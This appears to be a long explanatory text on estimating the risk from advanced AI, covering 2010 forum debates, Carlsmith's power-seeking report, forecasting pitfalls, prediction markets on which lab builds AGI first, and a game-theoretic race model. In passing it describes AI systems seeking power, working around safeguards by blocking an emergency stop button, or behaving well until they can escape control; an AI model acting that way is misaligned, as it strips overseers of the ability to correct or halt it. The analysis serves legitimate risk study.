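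Another reply worked backwards from the critic's one-in-a-billion estimate. The commenter put the chance of AGI in the "not-too-distant future" at 80%, but was willing to accept anything down to 1%. He then assumed that ten critical roles would be filled at random from everyone who might plausibly work on friendly AI. With N candidates and a 1% chance of AGI, Yudkowsky's chance is 0.01 × 10 / N, which equals 10⁻⁹ only if there are 100 million candidates as well qualified as he is. By the commenter's count, only 3.3 million people worked in computing and mathematics, and perhaps one in a hundred of them had heard of friendly AI. His assumptions give the following results for pools of different sizes.

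| Chance of AGI | People competing for ten roles | Yudkowsky's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 3.3 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 33,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 80% | 33,000 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

### How the critic defended it

The critic objected that researchers aren't interchangeable. He said that productivity in pure mathematics varies by many orders of magnitude, and he expected the same in work on friendly AI. But variation alone doesn't lower the chance we should assign to any particular person if we can't tell who the most productive people are. Suppose that 1% of the 33,000 candidates have practically all the chance of filling a role, so each has about 100 times the average chance. Someone who can't tell whether Yudkowsky is in that group should give him a 1% chance of being in it, and 1% of 100 times the average is the average.

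To get a lower figure, the critic needed evidence that Yudkowsky had a worse chance than the typical candidate. But he argued that thinking about friendly AI in 2010 was only weakly correlated with having the talent for it, which would leave Yudkowsky with roughly the average chance. The argument about self-taught researchers gives stronger support for a lower figure, but it would have to justify dividing Yudkowsky's chance by 3,000 to reduce the figure in the table's third row to one in a billion.

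The critic had a better objection, based on the order of events. The ten-roles calculation assumes that if AGI arrives, there will be a friendly AI project in which people played critical roles. If an unfriendly system comes first, there may be nothing left to contribute to. The three-factor calculation accounts for this with its 1%, but the ten-roles calculation doesn't. Multiplying the third row by the same 1% gives 3 × 10⁻⁸. To reach one in a billion, the critic then only has to divide by 30 for Yudkowsky's lack of formal training, which isn't outlandish. He never set out such a calculation, and it uses the most pessimistic value offered for AGI, but it makes his estimate look less absurd than his opponents thought.

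His opponents also went too far in their general claims. One of them, who wrote the ten-roles reply, held that giving AGI a chance below 1% would show severe overconfidence. The critic pointed out that this meant little without a date. Another reader asked about the chance that the first AI appears in a particular 50-year period about three million years from now. Three million years contain 60,000 such periods, and the first AI can appear in only one of them, so their average probability can't be above 1 in 60,000, and some of them must have a probability far below 1%. A defender of the 1% minimum therefore has to argue that the next few decades are special, for example because computers now exist and people are trying to build AI.

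In October 2010, the critic explained in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* that he had stated a startling conclusion imprecisely and before giving his reasons. He had meant it to apply to Yudkowsky's attempt to build a self-improving friendly AI unilaterally with a dozen or fewer people, but not to Yudkowsky's advocacy and networking, which he thought might be valuable.

The narrower event should have a lower probability. If only one in a hundred of the successful teams in the three-factor calculation were that small and worked alone, the probability would fall from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. For it to fall to 10⁻⁹, only one in 100,000 of those teams could fit that description. A reader asked for a new estimate of this event, but the critic put off giving one, partly because he doubted that people can assign numbers to small and unstable probabilities. In 2014 he added a note to *The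 Importance of Self-Doubt* saying that its criticisms didn't apply to MIRI at that time.

### Giving some weight to another model

The reader who had calculated 10⁻⁴ had a second argument, for people who preferred a model that gave 10⁻⁹. Unless they were nearly certain of their model, they should give some weight to his. With a 90% weight on theirs and 10% on his, the probability is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

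This calculation applies the law of total probability to models instead of projects. The pessimistic model makes almost no difference, since the result would still be 10⁻⁵ if that model gave a probability of zero. To keep the total near a billionth, a person would have to give the other model a weight of about one in 100,000 or less, which requires great confidence in their own reasoning about a technology that nobody has built.

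The critic replied that similar remarks could justify nearly anything. He left the explanation for later, but an example supports his point. Suppose a model gives a village chess club a 10⁻⁴ chance of building the first friendly AI. A 10% weight on that model would mean a 10⁻⁵ chance for the club. But the world has far more than 100,000 clubs, choirs and football teams, and only one group can be first. If someone made the same argument for each of them, the probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is incoherent. So proposing a model isn't enough to justify giving it a 10% weight.

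We can apply the same test to Yudkowsky's case. In 2010 very few people worked full time on friendly AI. Even if a thousand groups had had as good a claim as his, giving each a probability of 10⁻⁵ would add up to only 1%. His supporters could therefore use the argument without contradicting themselves, as long as they had a reason to take the 10⁻⁴ model seriously. The size of the weight is still a matter of judgement, and whether a chance of one in 100,000 is worth acting on is a separate question.

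Giving weight to more than one model also limits confidence in disaster. Someone whose main model puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 99.9999%, but who gives 10% weight to a model that puts it at 50%, should put the chance of survival at 5% or more.

### One in a million

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a broader argument against extreme probabilities in 2015. A research group had published an AI risk calculator whose lowest option for the chance of dangerous superintelligence within a century was 0.01%. People complained that they wanted to answer one in a million. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at one in a million or less.

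Alexander's evidence came from experiments in which people answer true-or-false questions and state how sure they are. When people say they are 99% sure, they are wrong about 20% of the time. When they say the chance of error is one in a million, they are wrong about 5% of the time, which is 50,000 times too often. Experimenters often choose hard or misleading questions, so these figures may overstate how overconfident people are in general. But the future of AI is also hard to predict, and the factor of 50,000 could be reduced a great deal and still show large overconfidence.

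He also noted that a million such predictions, at 25 to a page, would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. A person who claims one-in-a-million confidence should expect that if they filled those books with equally difficult predictions about the next century's technology, only one would be wrong.

Anyone who gives an event a low probability must also give a low probability to every route to it. Alexander supposed a 1% chance that genetic engineering produces people far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, and a 1% chance that they would then invent human-level AI within the century. That route alone gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. He also considered a theory that a rat's brain already contains the difficult part of intelligence and that the rest is mostly a matter of scale. If the theory has a 10% chance of being right and researchers have a 10% chance of reaching the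 level of a rat, the probability is 1 in 100. Someone who gives human-level AI a probability of one in a million has to reject these numbers with great confidence, and may never have thought about either route.

Alexander accepted that some very small probabilities are reasonable. A particular lottery ticket can be given less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning because we know roughly how many tickets there are and that each is equally likely to win. The one-in-a-billion estimate for Yudkowsky is only partly like this. It resembles a claim about a single ticket because it concerns one named person in one role, and the ten-roles reply was in effect an attempt to count the tickets. But nobody knew how many there were or whether the draw was fair. A person can have a very small chance of being the one who succeeds even if somebody is likely to succeed, so Alexander's argument counts more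 against the one-in-a-million estimate for human-level AI than against the 2010 critic's estimate for Yudkowsky.

### Safer or first

The chain rule can also compare strategies. In another LessWrong discussion from 2010, a commenter asked whether a well-meaning project should work out a mathematical theory of friendliness before building anything. He used four letters:

- W: the project wins the race to build an AI powerful enough to protect humanity from later ones;
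- G: people can use the project's AI to achieve a good outcome;
- F: the project formalises friendliness first;
- O: the project takes some other promising route.

The project should choose whichever of these products is larger:

P(G | W, F) × P(W | F) or P(G | W, O) × P(W | O).

Formalising friendliness first may make G more likely if the project wins, but it takes time, which makes W less likely. The commenter thought it would take an enormous amount of time, and put P(W | F) many orders of magnitude below P(W | O). He put P(G | W, O) at more than 1%. If that is right, the other route is better whenever it makes winning at least 100 times as likely, since P(G | W, F) can't be above 1.

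Defenders of the institute's approach disputed the 1%. They argued that only a small share of the minds people might build would have goals compatible with human values, and that an AI pursuing a goal would work around its safeguards, for instance by preventing anyone from pressing its emergency stop button. The commenter answered that programmers don't pick minds at random. For P(G | W, O) to be below 1%, the commenter argued, bugs would have to be so severe, and go unnoticed for so long, that they caused catastrophe more than 99% of the time despite human supervision.

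Either side can win with numbers it would find natural. All of these are invented.

| | P(W) | P(G if the project wins) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers favouring O: formalise first | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| Numbers favouring O: other route | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Numbers favouring F: formalise first | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| Numbers favouring F: other route | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

In the first pair the other route is about 56 times as good, and in the second pair formalising first is 16 times as good. P(W | F) changes the most, rising by a factor of 200. These results depended less on whether the other route is safe than on how long a theory of friendliness would take.

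The comparison also leaves out what happens if the project loses. Suppose that whoever wins instead has a 10% chance of a good outcome. With the numbers that favoured O, the full probability of a good outcome is 0.005 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.095 for the other route, and 0.00009 + 0.9999 × 0.1, or about 0.100, for formalising first. Formalising first comes out slightly ahead, because a project that rushes and wins displaces a rival whose system would have been twice as likely to turn out well. The original comparison is valid only if losing, under either strategy, is about as bad as an unfriendly AI. Many people at the institute believed that losing was that bad, but a company that expects its rivals to be fairly careful shouldn't use the comparison.

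### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

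| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
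| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46% or from 65% to 75%, would be enough to double the total, and lowering them by a similar proportion would halve it. Few people can tell whether their confidence in such a premise is 40% or 46%.

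The report makes it easy to see where readers disagree. A reader who thinks training AI to be safe will be fairly easy can lower the probability of the third premise to 10% and get a total of 1.3%, and someone else can then dispute that 10%. The premises don't cover which project is first or whether the system that causes the disaster is the first of its kind. They also leave out other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse, so a reader who accepts every factor should put the total risk from AI somewhat above 5%.

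### Long chains and many routes

Yudkowsky argues that estimates made this way tend to be too low, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, in an article on Arbital, is a 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for US president. At 50% for each stage, the chance of getting through all six is 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

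One nomination doesn't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but a simple model shows how the method can fail. Suppose we don't know whether a candidate is strong or weak and think both equally likely. A strong candidate passes each stage with probability 0.8, and a weak one with probability 0.2. Each stage considered alone has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

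0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.13,

or about eight times as much. Passing the first stage is evidence that the candidate is strong, so the chance of passing the second is already 0.68, and the chance of passing the third, given the first two, is 0.76. Someone who pictures each stage separately keeps using 0.5.

Yudkowsky adds two other causes of underestimates. The first is that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1, so a chain with more stages gets a lower total even when the extra stages are nearly certain. Ten stages at 90% each give a total of 35%. The second is that a list of stages can leave out ways the event could happen without all of them. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, objected that its structure encourages such underestimates, and his own estimate was far higher.

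A later essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, multiplied ten steps and got 0.4%. Its typical factor was about 58%, so a reader could find every step slightly more likely than not and still end up with a tiny probability. One commenter objected that the steps were positively correlated, so the joint probability must be higher than the product. For example, cheaper computing for AI is more likely in a world where chip and power production has massively expanded. But the essay's factors were meant to be conditional on the earlier steps, and if they were, multiplying them is correct. The objection would then be that the later factors weren't raised enough, which nobody can check from the arithmetic. Another commenter asked for examples of the method succeeding or failing elsewhere. The discussion produced only a handful of uses, too few to show whether people who multiply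 stages do worse than people who guess the total directly.

Long chains can also bias an estimate of disaster upwards, if the steps are conditions for safety. Soares argued in 2022 that humanity survives advanced AI only if many separate things go right. If there are ten such things and each has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. But failures can be correlated too. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is easy to control, in which case none of the ten fails, and that otherwise each has an independent 10% chance of failing. Each still has a 5% chance of failing overall, but the chance that at least one fails drops to 33%.

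Psychologists have also found that people give an event a higher total probability when they estimate its possible causes separately. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%, but when they estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Listing ten ways for AI to kill everyone may similarly inflate an estimate, while listing ten conditions that AI must meet before it can do so may deflate it. A sensible check is to list both the ways disaster could happen and the ways people could prevent it, and see whether the two totals add up to 1, since at least one total must be wrong if they don't.

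### Bates and the geometric mean

In 2022 Alex Bates used Carlsmith's premises to get a much lower estimate. He collected different people's probabilities for each premise, had a computer draw one answer per premise, multiplied the draws, and repeated this many times. The products varied widely, but most were small because one very low factor makes the whole product low. Bates summarised them with a geometric mean and got a risk of about 1.6%. He considered ordinary averages misleading here, and stressed that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

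The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and a very low estimate can cancel out a very high one when it is used. Suppose three equally credible draws give a risk of 0.1%, 2% and 40%. Their ordinary average is 14%, but their geometric mean is 2%, because 2% is 20 times the lowest estimate and the highest is 20 times 2%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, which forecasters often prefer, gives a similar result of about 2.3%.

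Critics answer that the geometric mean is the wrong average for a bet. As with the survey answers, the fair price of a one-dollar ticket on catastrophe is the ordinary average, here 14 cents, so someone who sells such tickets for two cents should expect to lose 12 cents on each. Two of the three draws are at or below 2%, but the third is high enough to raise the overall risk to 14%. The geometric mean also falls to zero if any single draw is zero, however high the others are.

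Bates took his approach from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. In it, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the average estimate of the number of civilisations can be large even if there is a good chance that we are alone. They wanted the probability that the number is zero, which depends on the spread of the estimates. But Bates's draws are already probabilities of the event he was interested in, so by the law of total probability, the overall probability is their ordinary average.

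The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when the numbers come from separate forecasters, each of whom knows something the others don't. Forecasts pooled this way have often scored well on questions with known answers. But a single one of Bates's products may combine an optimist's probability for the first premise with a pessimist's for the second. Suppose one person gives two premises 90% each and another gives them 10% each. Their own products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If the computer draws the probability for each premise separately, the average product falls to 25%, because the mixture includes combinations that neither person believes.

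The 2010 argument also depends on the choice of mean. With weights of 90% on 10⁻⁹ and 10% on 10⁻⁴, the ordinary average is 10⁻⁵, as Yudkowsky's defender calculated. The weighted geometric mean is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, close to the critic's original figure. Anyone who uses the geometric mean to lower the estimated risk of catastrophe should also accept that Yudkowsky's chance of preventing one was a few in a billion.

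## Estimating which project will be first, and how safe it will be

As in the invented table of projects, the risk that the first AGI is unfriendly is a sum over projects:

P(unfriendly AI first) = Σ P(project first) × P(unfriendly | project first).

Forecasters have worked much more on which project will build AGI first than on how safe each project's AGI would be. The odds for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to look up, but published estimates of how likely each company's system would be to turn out unfriendly are hard to find. The Metaculus forecasters who put the chance of extinction five years after AGI at 1% don't give separate figures for an AGI from Google and one from OpenAI.

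### Who forecasters expect to win

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened on 7 August 2025. In its first few months, 61 forecasters made Alphabet, Google's parent company, the favourite. By June 2026 the question had 78 forecasters, and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Play-money traders on Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* preferred OpenAI.

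| Forecast | Google or Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first months (2025) | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% |
| Manifold, April 2025 | 20% | 31% | 16% |
| Manifold, November 2025 | 24% | 29% | 12% |

Almost all of Anthropic's eight-point rise on Metaculus came from the share given to everyone outside the leading three, which fell from 26% to 19%. If the published figure were a simple average, and none of the first 61 forecasters had changed their minds, the 17 newcomers would have had to give Anthropic 56% on average. So some of the original forecasters probably changed their minds. But with so few forecasters, a handful of strong opinions can move the figure by several points.

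By October 2026, 98 people had forecast who would build the first AGI, while about 1,900 had forecast when the first general AI would arrive. The developer question closes on 31 December 2075. Most forecasters expect an answer long before then, but they may still wait years for a score, so they have little reason to check their forecasts every month.

Forecasters on Metaculus also give an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation, and an 11% chance that it will be part of a government project. Manifold's traders gave governments a 9% chance in November 2025. Both groups would know little about a secret government project, however.

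The two sites have different favourites partly because their questions differ. Manifold's question counts Microsoft with OpenAI, and the winner is the first to show the public an AI that matches human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. If nobody has done so by 2030, the market pays out on whoever has made the most progress. The median date on Metaculus for the first general AI, under another definition, is November 2030. If that is about right, Manifold's traders are mostly betting on who will be ahead at the end of 2029.

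### Building AGI and announcing it

Traders on other markets bet on whether a company will announce AGI. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing it in the following year. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* counts only an explicit statement by a company that it has achieved AGI, so phrases such as "near-AGI" don't qualify, whatever the system can do. Traders there put the chance of such a statement before 2031 at 73%.

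A company might announce AGI without having built it, for instance to attract investors. It might also build AGI and say nothing, to keep rivals or regulators from reacting. So the odds that a company announces AGI depend on how boastful it is as well as on how capable its systems are. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI a 14% chance each of announcing AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind 12%. xAI was level with Anthropic and OpenAI even though it was well behind both in forecasts of who would build AGI. Google DeepMind, which Metaculus forecasters thought most likely to build it, came last, although a two-point gap in a small market means little.

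The same difference may explain an apparent contradiction between Manifold markets. According to The Information, Google DeepMind was the favourite in two markets on who would develop AGI first, while OpenAI was the favourite in the market on who would reveal it.

In the sum over projects, the first project is the first that builds the system, rather than announces it. An unfriendly AI could do its damage before any announcement, and a project that had lost control of its system might never make one.

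### From today's leader to the eventual winner

The easiest way to guess which project will be first is to look at which is ahead now. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

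The leading company changes less often than the leading model. In Epoch AI's later table of record-setting models, one OpenAI model replaced another in eight of the 17 changes of leader. Between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI led about 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google 5%. The forecasters who favour Alphabet must therefore be weighing something other than past leads, perhaps its money, its chips or its long record in research.

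Epoch's dates also allow a rough test of whether knowing the current leader helps predict who will lead a year later. When OpenAI led, it also led a year later about 91% of the time, compared with about 94% when it didn't. So knowing who led on a given day didn't improve the prediction beyond knowing that OpenAI usually led. The sample is small, since the leading company changed only nine times, and OpenAI's usual advantage may not last until somebody builds AGI.

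Sometimes it isn't even clear who is ahead. In the later table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 162.5, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, but either score could easily be off by three points. An earlier edition from Epoch AI had them in the opposite order, with Anthropic's model at 161.0 and OpenAI's at 161.3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September with 167, according to Epoch's page on that model. The index also gives little information about unreleased systems, which could include the most capable ones.

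A forecaster also has to allow for not knowing when the race will end. A project's chance of being first is

P(A first) = Σ P(first AGI arrives in period t) × P(A gets there first | it arrives in t).

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 0.3 probability of arriving within two years and a 0.7 probability of arriving later. Because project A is ahead today, they give it a 0.6 probability of being first if AGI arrives early, but only 0.25 if it arrives later. A's overall probability of being first is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.355. A second forecaster who agrees with the 0.6 and 0.25 but gives early arrival a probability of only 0.1 gets 0.285. On Metaculus, the range for the first general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036, so disagreement about timing alone could explain much of the disagreement about which project will be first.

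Traders have found it hard to pick a winner even in short races. In April 2025, traders on Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* gave OpenAI 32%, Google 17% and Anthropic 14%. The question's creator planned to settle it by personal judgement, but OpenAI led Epoch's index at the end of the year. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave OpenAI 32%, Anthropic 26% and Google 23%. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of about 30% in July, and in September a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under its standard conditions.

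OpenAI was the favourite in both cases and seems to have won both. Two results are too few to tell whether 32% was the right probability. But traders put three companies within nine percentage points of each other in a race that ended four months later, so anyone who gives one company an 80% chance of building the first AGI should have a reason to expect it to pull ahead of the others.

### Musk's estimate for OpenAI

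Musk co-founded OpenAI and left in February 2018. In an email to its leaders on 26 December that year, he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with Google and its AI lab DeepMind at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He said that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. Fortune (2024) reports that after Musk sued OpenAI, the company published emails from him to show that he had backed its plans to become a for-profit business.

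OpenAI has since held the top place on Epoch's index for most of the period the index covers, but the 0% estimate was conditional on no dramatic change. According to a timeline from OpenAI, the company announced a capped-profit business, which limits what investors can earn, in March 2019, and Microsoft later became its largest investor. A bet on Musk's claim would therefore have been refunded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted much of the claim, writing in an October 2020 email listed by Internal Tech Emails that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars.

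Musk had made a worse prediction earlier in 2018. According to OpenAI's timeline, he said in January that the organisation was heading for certain failure unless it merged into Tesla, his car company. OpenAI also reports that in February he endorsed as "exactly right" an email describing Tesla as the only path with any hope of matching Google. OpenAI never merged with Tesla, and it didn't fail. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while fighting him in court, but the February email is hard to interpret differently.

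Musk mistakenly treated the ways of raising money that he knew about as the only ones. In the December email, he also misjudged the contenders, writing that humanity's future was in the hands of Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. Anthropic didn't exist yet, and Musk himself didn't start xAI until 2023. In November 2025, Manifold's traders gave those two companies a combined 22% chance of revealing AGI first. A forecaster in 2018 who divided nearly all the probability among existing organisations would have left far too little for projects that nobody had founded yet.

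The email was also an attempt to get OpenAI to raise more money, and a warning like this can change the plans it was based on. If OpenAI's leaders raised the billions partly because Musk warned that they had no chance otherwise, their later success doesn't show that he was wrong about their chances without the money.

### A model of the race

To estimate the risk if a project wins, a forecaster has to judge how careful the project would be near the end of the race, when it might be less careful than it is today. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2013) used game theory to work out how much caution teams would give up to win.

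In their model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters in the race compared with cutting precautions. At μ = 2, the gap between the most and least capable teams possible counts twice as much as the gap between no precautions and complete safety. If μ is close to 0, a team can win only by taking risks.

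Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's early history illustrates what enmity can be like in practice. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that if AGI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. A 2017 email from OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, mentioned Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. People with that fear would accept a considerable risk of disaster to stop Google from winning.

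Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

**Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, since its own win is worth s on average and the rival's is worth s × (1 − e). But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

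s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n),

up to the maximum of 1. More rivals or more enmity means less safety.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A more capable team is more likely to win anyway, so it has less reason to take risks. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses s = c / (en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

**If every team knows every team's capability**, the outcome depends on Δ, the gap in capability between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the best team's level. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the best team win is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to compete if s is at most Δ / e, so the best team chooses that level, or 1 if Δ / e is greater than 1. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the best team's safety level is 0.3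 and the risk of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 40%.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the total risk of disaster. With μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these results.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
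| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These results show how risk can rise with enmity, the number of teams and, more surprisingly, information. Teams that know nothing take fewer risks because they can't tell whether they are behind or whether a rival is close. Nobody knows how to measure μ or e for real companies, so the results aren't forecasts.

The results about information and the number of teams have exceptions. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability, but 67% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can also make the race slightly safer. If teams know only their own capability, with μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

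### What the model assumes

The model's most important assumption is that precautions only slow a team down. But if customers refuse to buy an AI that ignores instructions, some safety work helps a company compete, so racing companies have less reason to skip it. Customers might not create the same incentive to prevent rarer failures, such as a system that behaves well until it can escape control, so the assumption may hold for only some precautions.

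In the model, each team also knows exactly how much risk it is taking and chooses its level of safety only once. All teams have the same enmity towards one another, and only the first AI matters. Real teams disagree about the risk by large factors, as the published estimates of catastrophe show. Armstrong and colleagues deliberately left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They also noted that friendlier teams might agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium, which would make the race safer than the formulas imply.

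In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" said that AI projects knew almost nothing about their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now know much more about their relative positions. Epoch's index and similar tests let each of them see roughly how far behind the others' released models are, although nobody knows how far any of them is from AGI. If the paper's model is right that such information increases the danger, this has probably made the race more dangerous than it was in 2013.

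### Why the two estimates depend on each other

If how careful a project is affects its chance of being first, being first is evidence about how careful it was. A forecaster therefore can't multiply that chance by a separate estimate of how careful the project is.

In this invented example, a forecaster can't tell whether project A will be careful or hasty near the end of the race, and gives each a 50% chance.

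| How A behaves | Chance that A is first | Risk that its system is unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 5% |
| Hasty | 30% | 25% |

Suppose project A is equally likely to be careful or hasty. If it is careful, it has a 10% chance of being first and a 5% risk of building an unfriendly system. If it is hasty, those figures are 30% and 25%. The probability that A is first and builds an unfriendly system is then 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 4%. Multiplying A's average chance of being first (20%) by its average risk (15%) gives only 3%, because this ignores that haste raises both. If A is first, it was probably hasty, so the risk given that it is first is 0.04 / 0.20 = 20%, not 15%.

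If some teams underestimate how dangerous their systems are, they will skip more precautions and, other things being equal, be more likely to finish first. An estimate of the winner's risk based on a survey of how careful companies are on average would then be too low.

But in the equilibria that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the most capable team always wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions. When teams know only their own capability, the most capable team is also the safest, because it has the least need to take risks. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the average team has a safety level of 0.2, while the winner's is 0.33 on average. Someone who assumed that the winner was a typical team would put the risk of disaster at 80%, when it is 67%.

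So winning could be evidence of haste or of a comfortable lead. Which matters more depends on how much the teams differ in capability and in their attitude to danger. The model covers differences in capability but gives every team the same attitude. In reality both vary, and there is little evidence about which varies more. A reasonable approach is to imagine that project A has just built the first AGI, ask what probably happened in the preceding year, including how far ahead A was, and then judge the risk. The size of the lead matters because two years leaves time for months of testing, while two weeks may not be enough to finish the tests.

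### Adding up the projects

Suppose one project's system would be unfriendly with probability 5% if it were first, and any other project's with probability 15%. If the safer project has a 30% chance of being first, and somebody is certain to build an AGI, the total risk is

0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 12%.

If ten points of winning chance move from the others to the safer project, the total falls by one point, to 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 11%. In general, the total changes by the probability that moves times the difference between the projects' risks. A shift as large as Anthropic's eight-point rise on Metaculus would change the total by 0.8 points if the risks differed by ten points, and wouldn't change it if every project were equally risky. A forecaster who thinks it matters a great deal which project wins must therefore believe that the projects differ a great deal in risk, and the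 published odds on the race contain no evidence about that.

The one-point improvement also depends on nobody changing their behaviour. If the safer project gains its ten points by cutting precautions, and its risk rises from 5% to 7.5%, the total risk returns to 12%. If the other projects respond to its progress by cutting their own precautions, a rise in their risk from 15% to about 16.7% would also cancel the improvement. Few people could tell whether a company's risk was 15% or 16.7%, so it may be unclear whether the total risk would rise or fall.

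Projects that nobody can name also make the total hard to estimate. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave "Other" a 10.5% chance of developing the first AGI. Depending on how careful such a project was, it could add between 0 and 10.5 percentage points to the total. That range is wider than the difference between 5% and 15% for all the other projects.

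## How an estimate should change with new information

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI project will build unfriendly AI first will keep hearing news that bears on that estimate, such as the release of a stronger model, an accident or a researcher's resignation. To decide how far each item should move the estimate, they have to judge how probable the news would be if unfriendly AI will be built first, and how probable it would be if not. Bayes's rule combines these two probabilities with the earlier estimate to give a new one.

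### Bayes's rule

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To get the new odds, multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio. With H for the claim and E for the evidence,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

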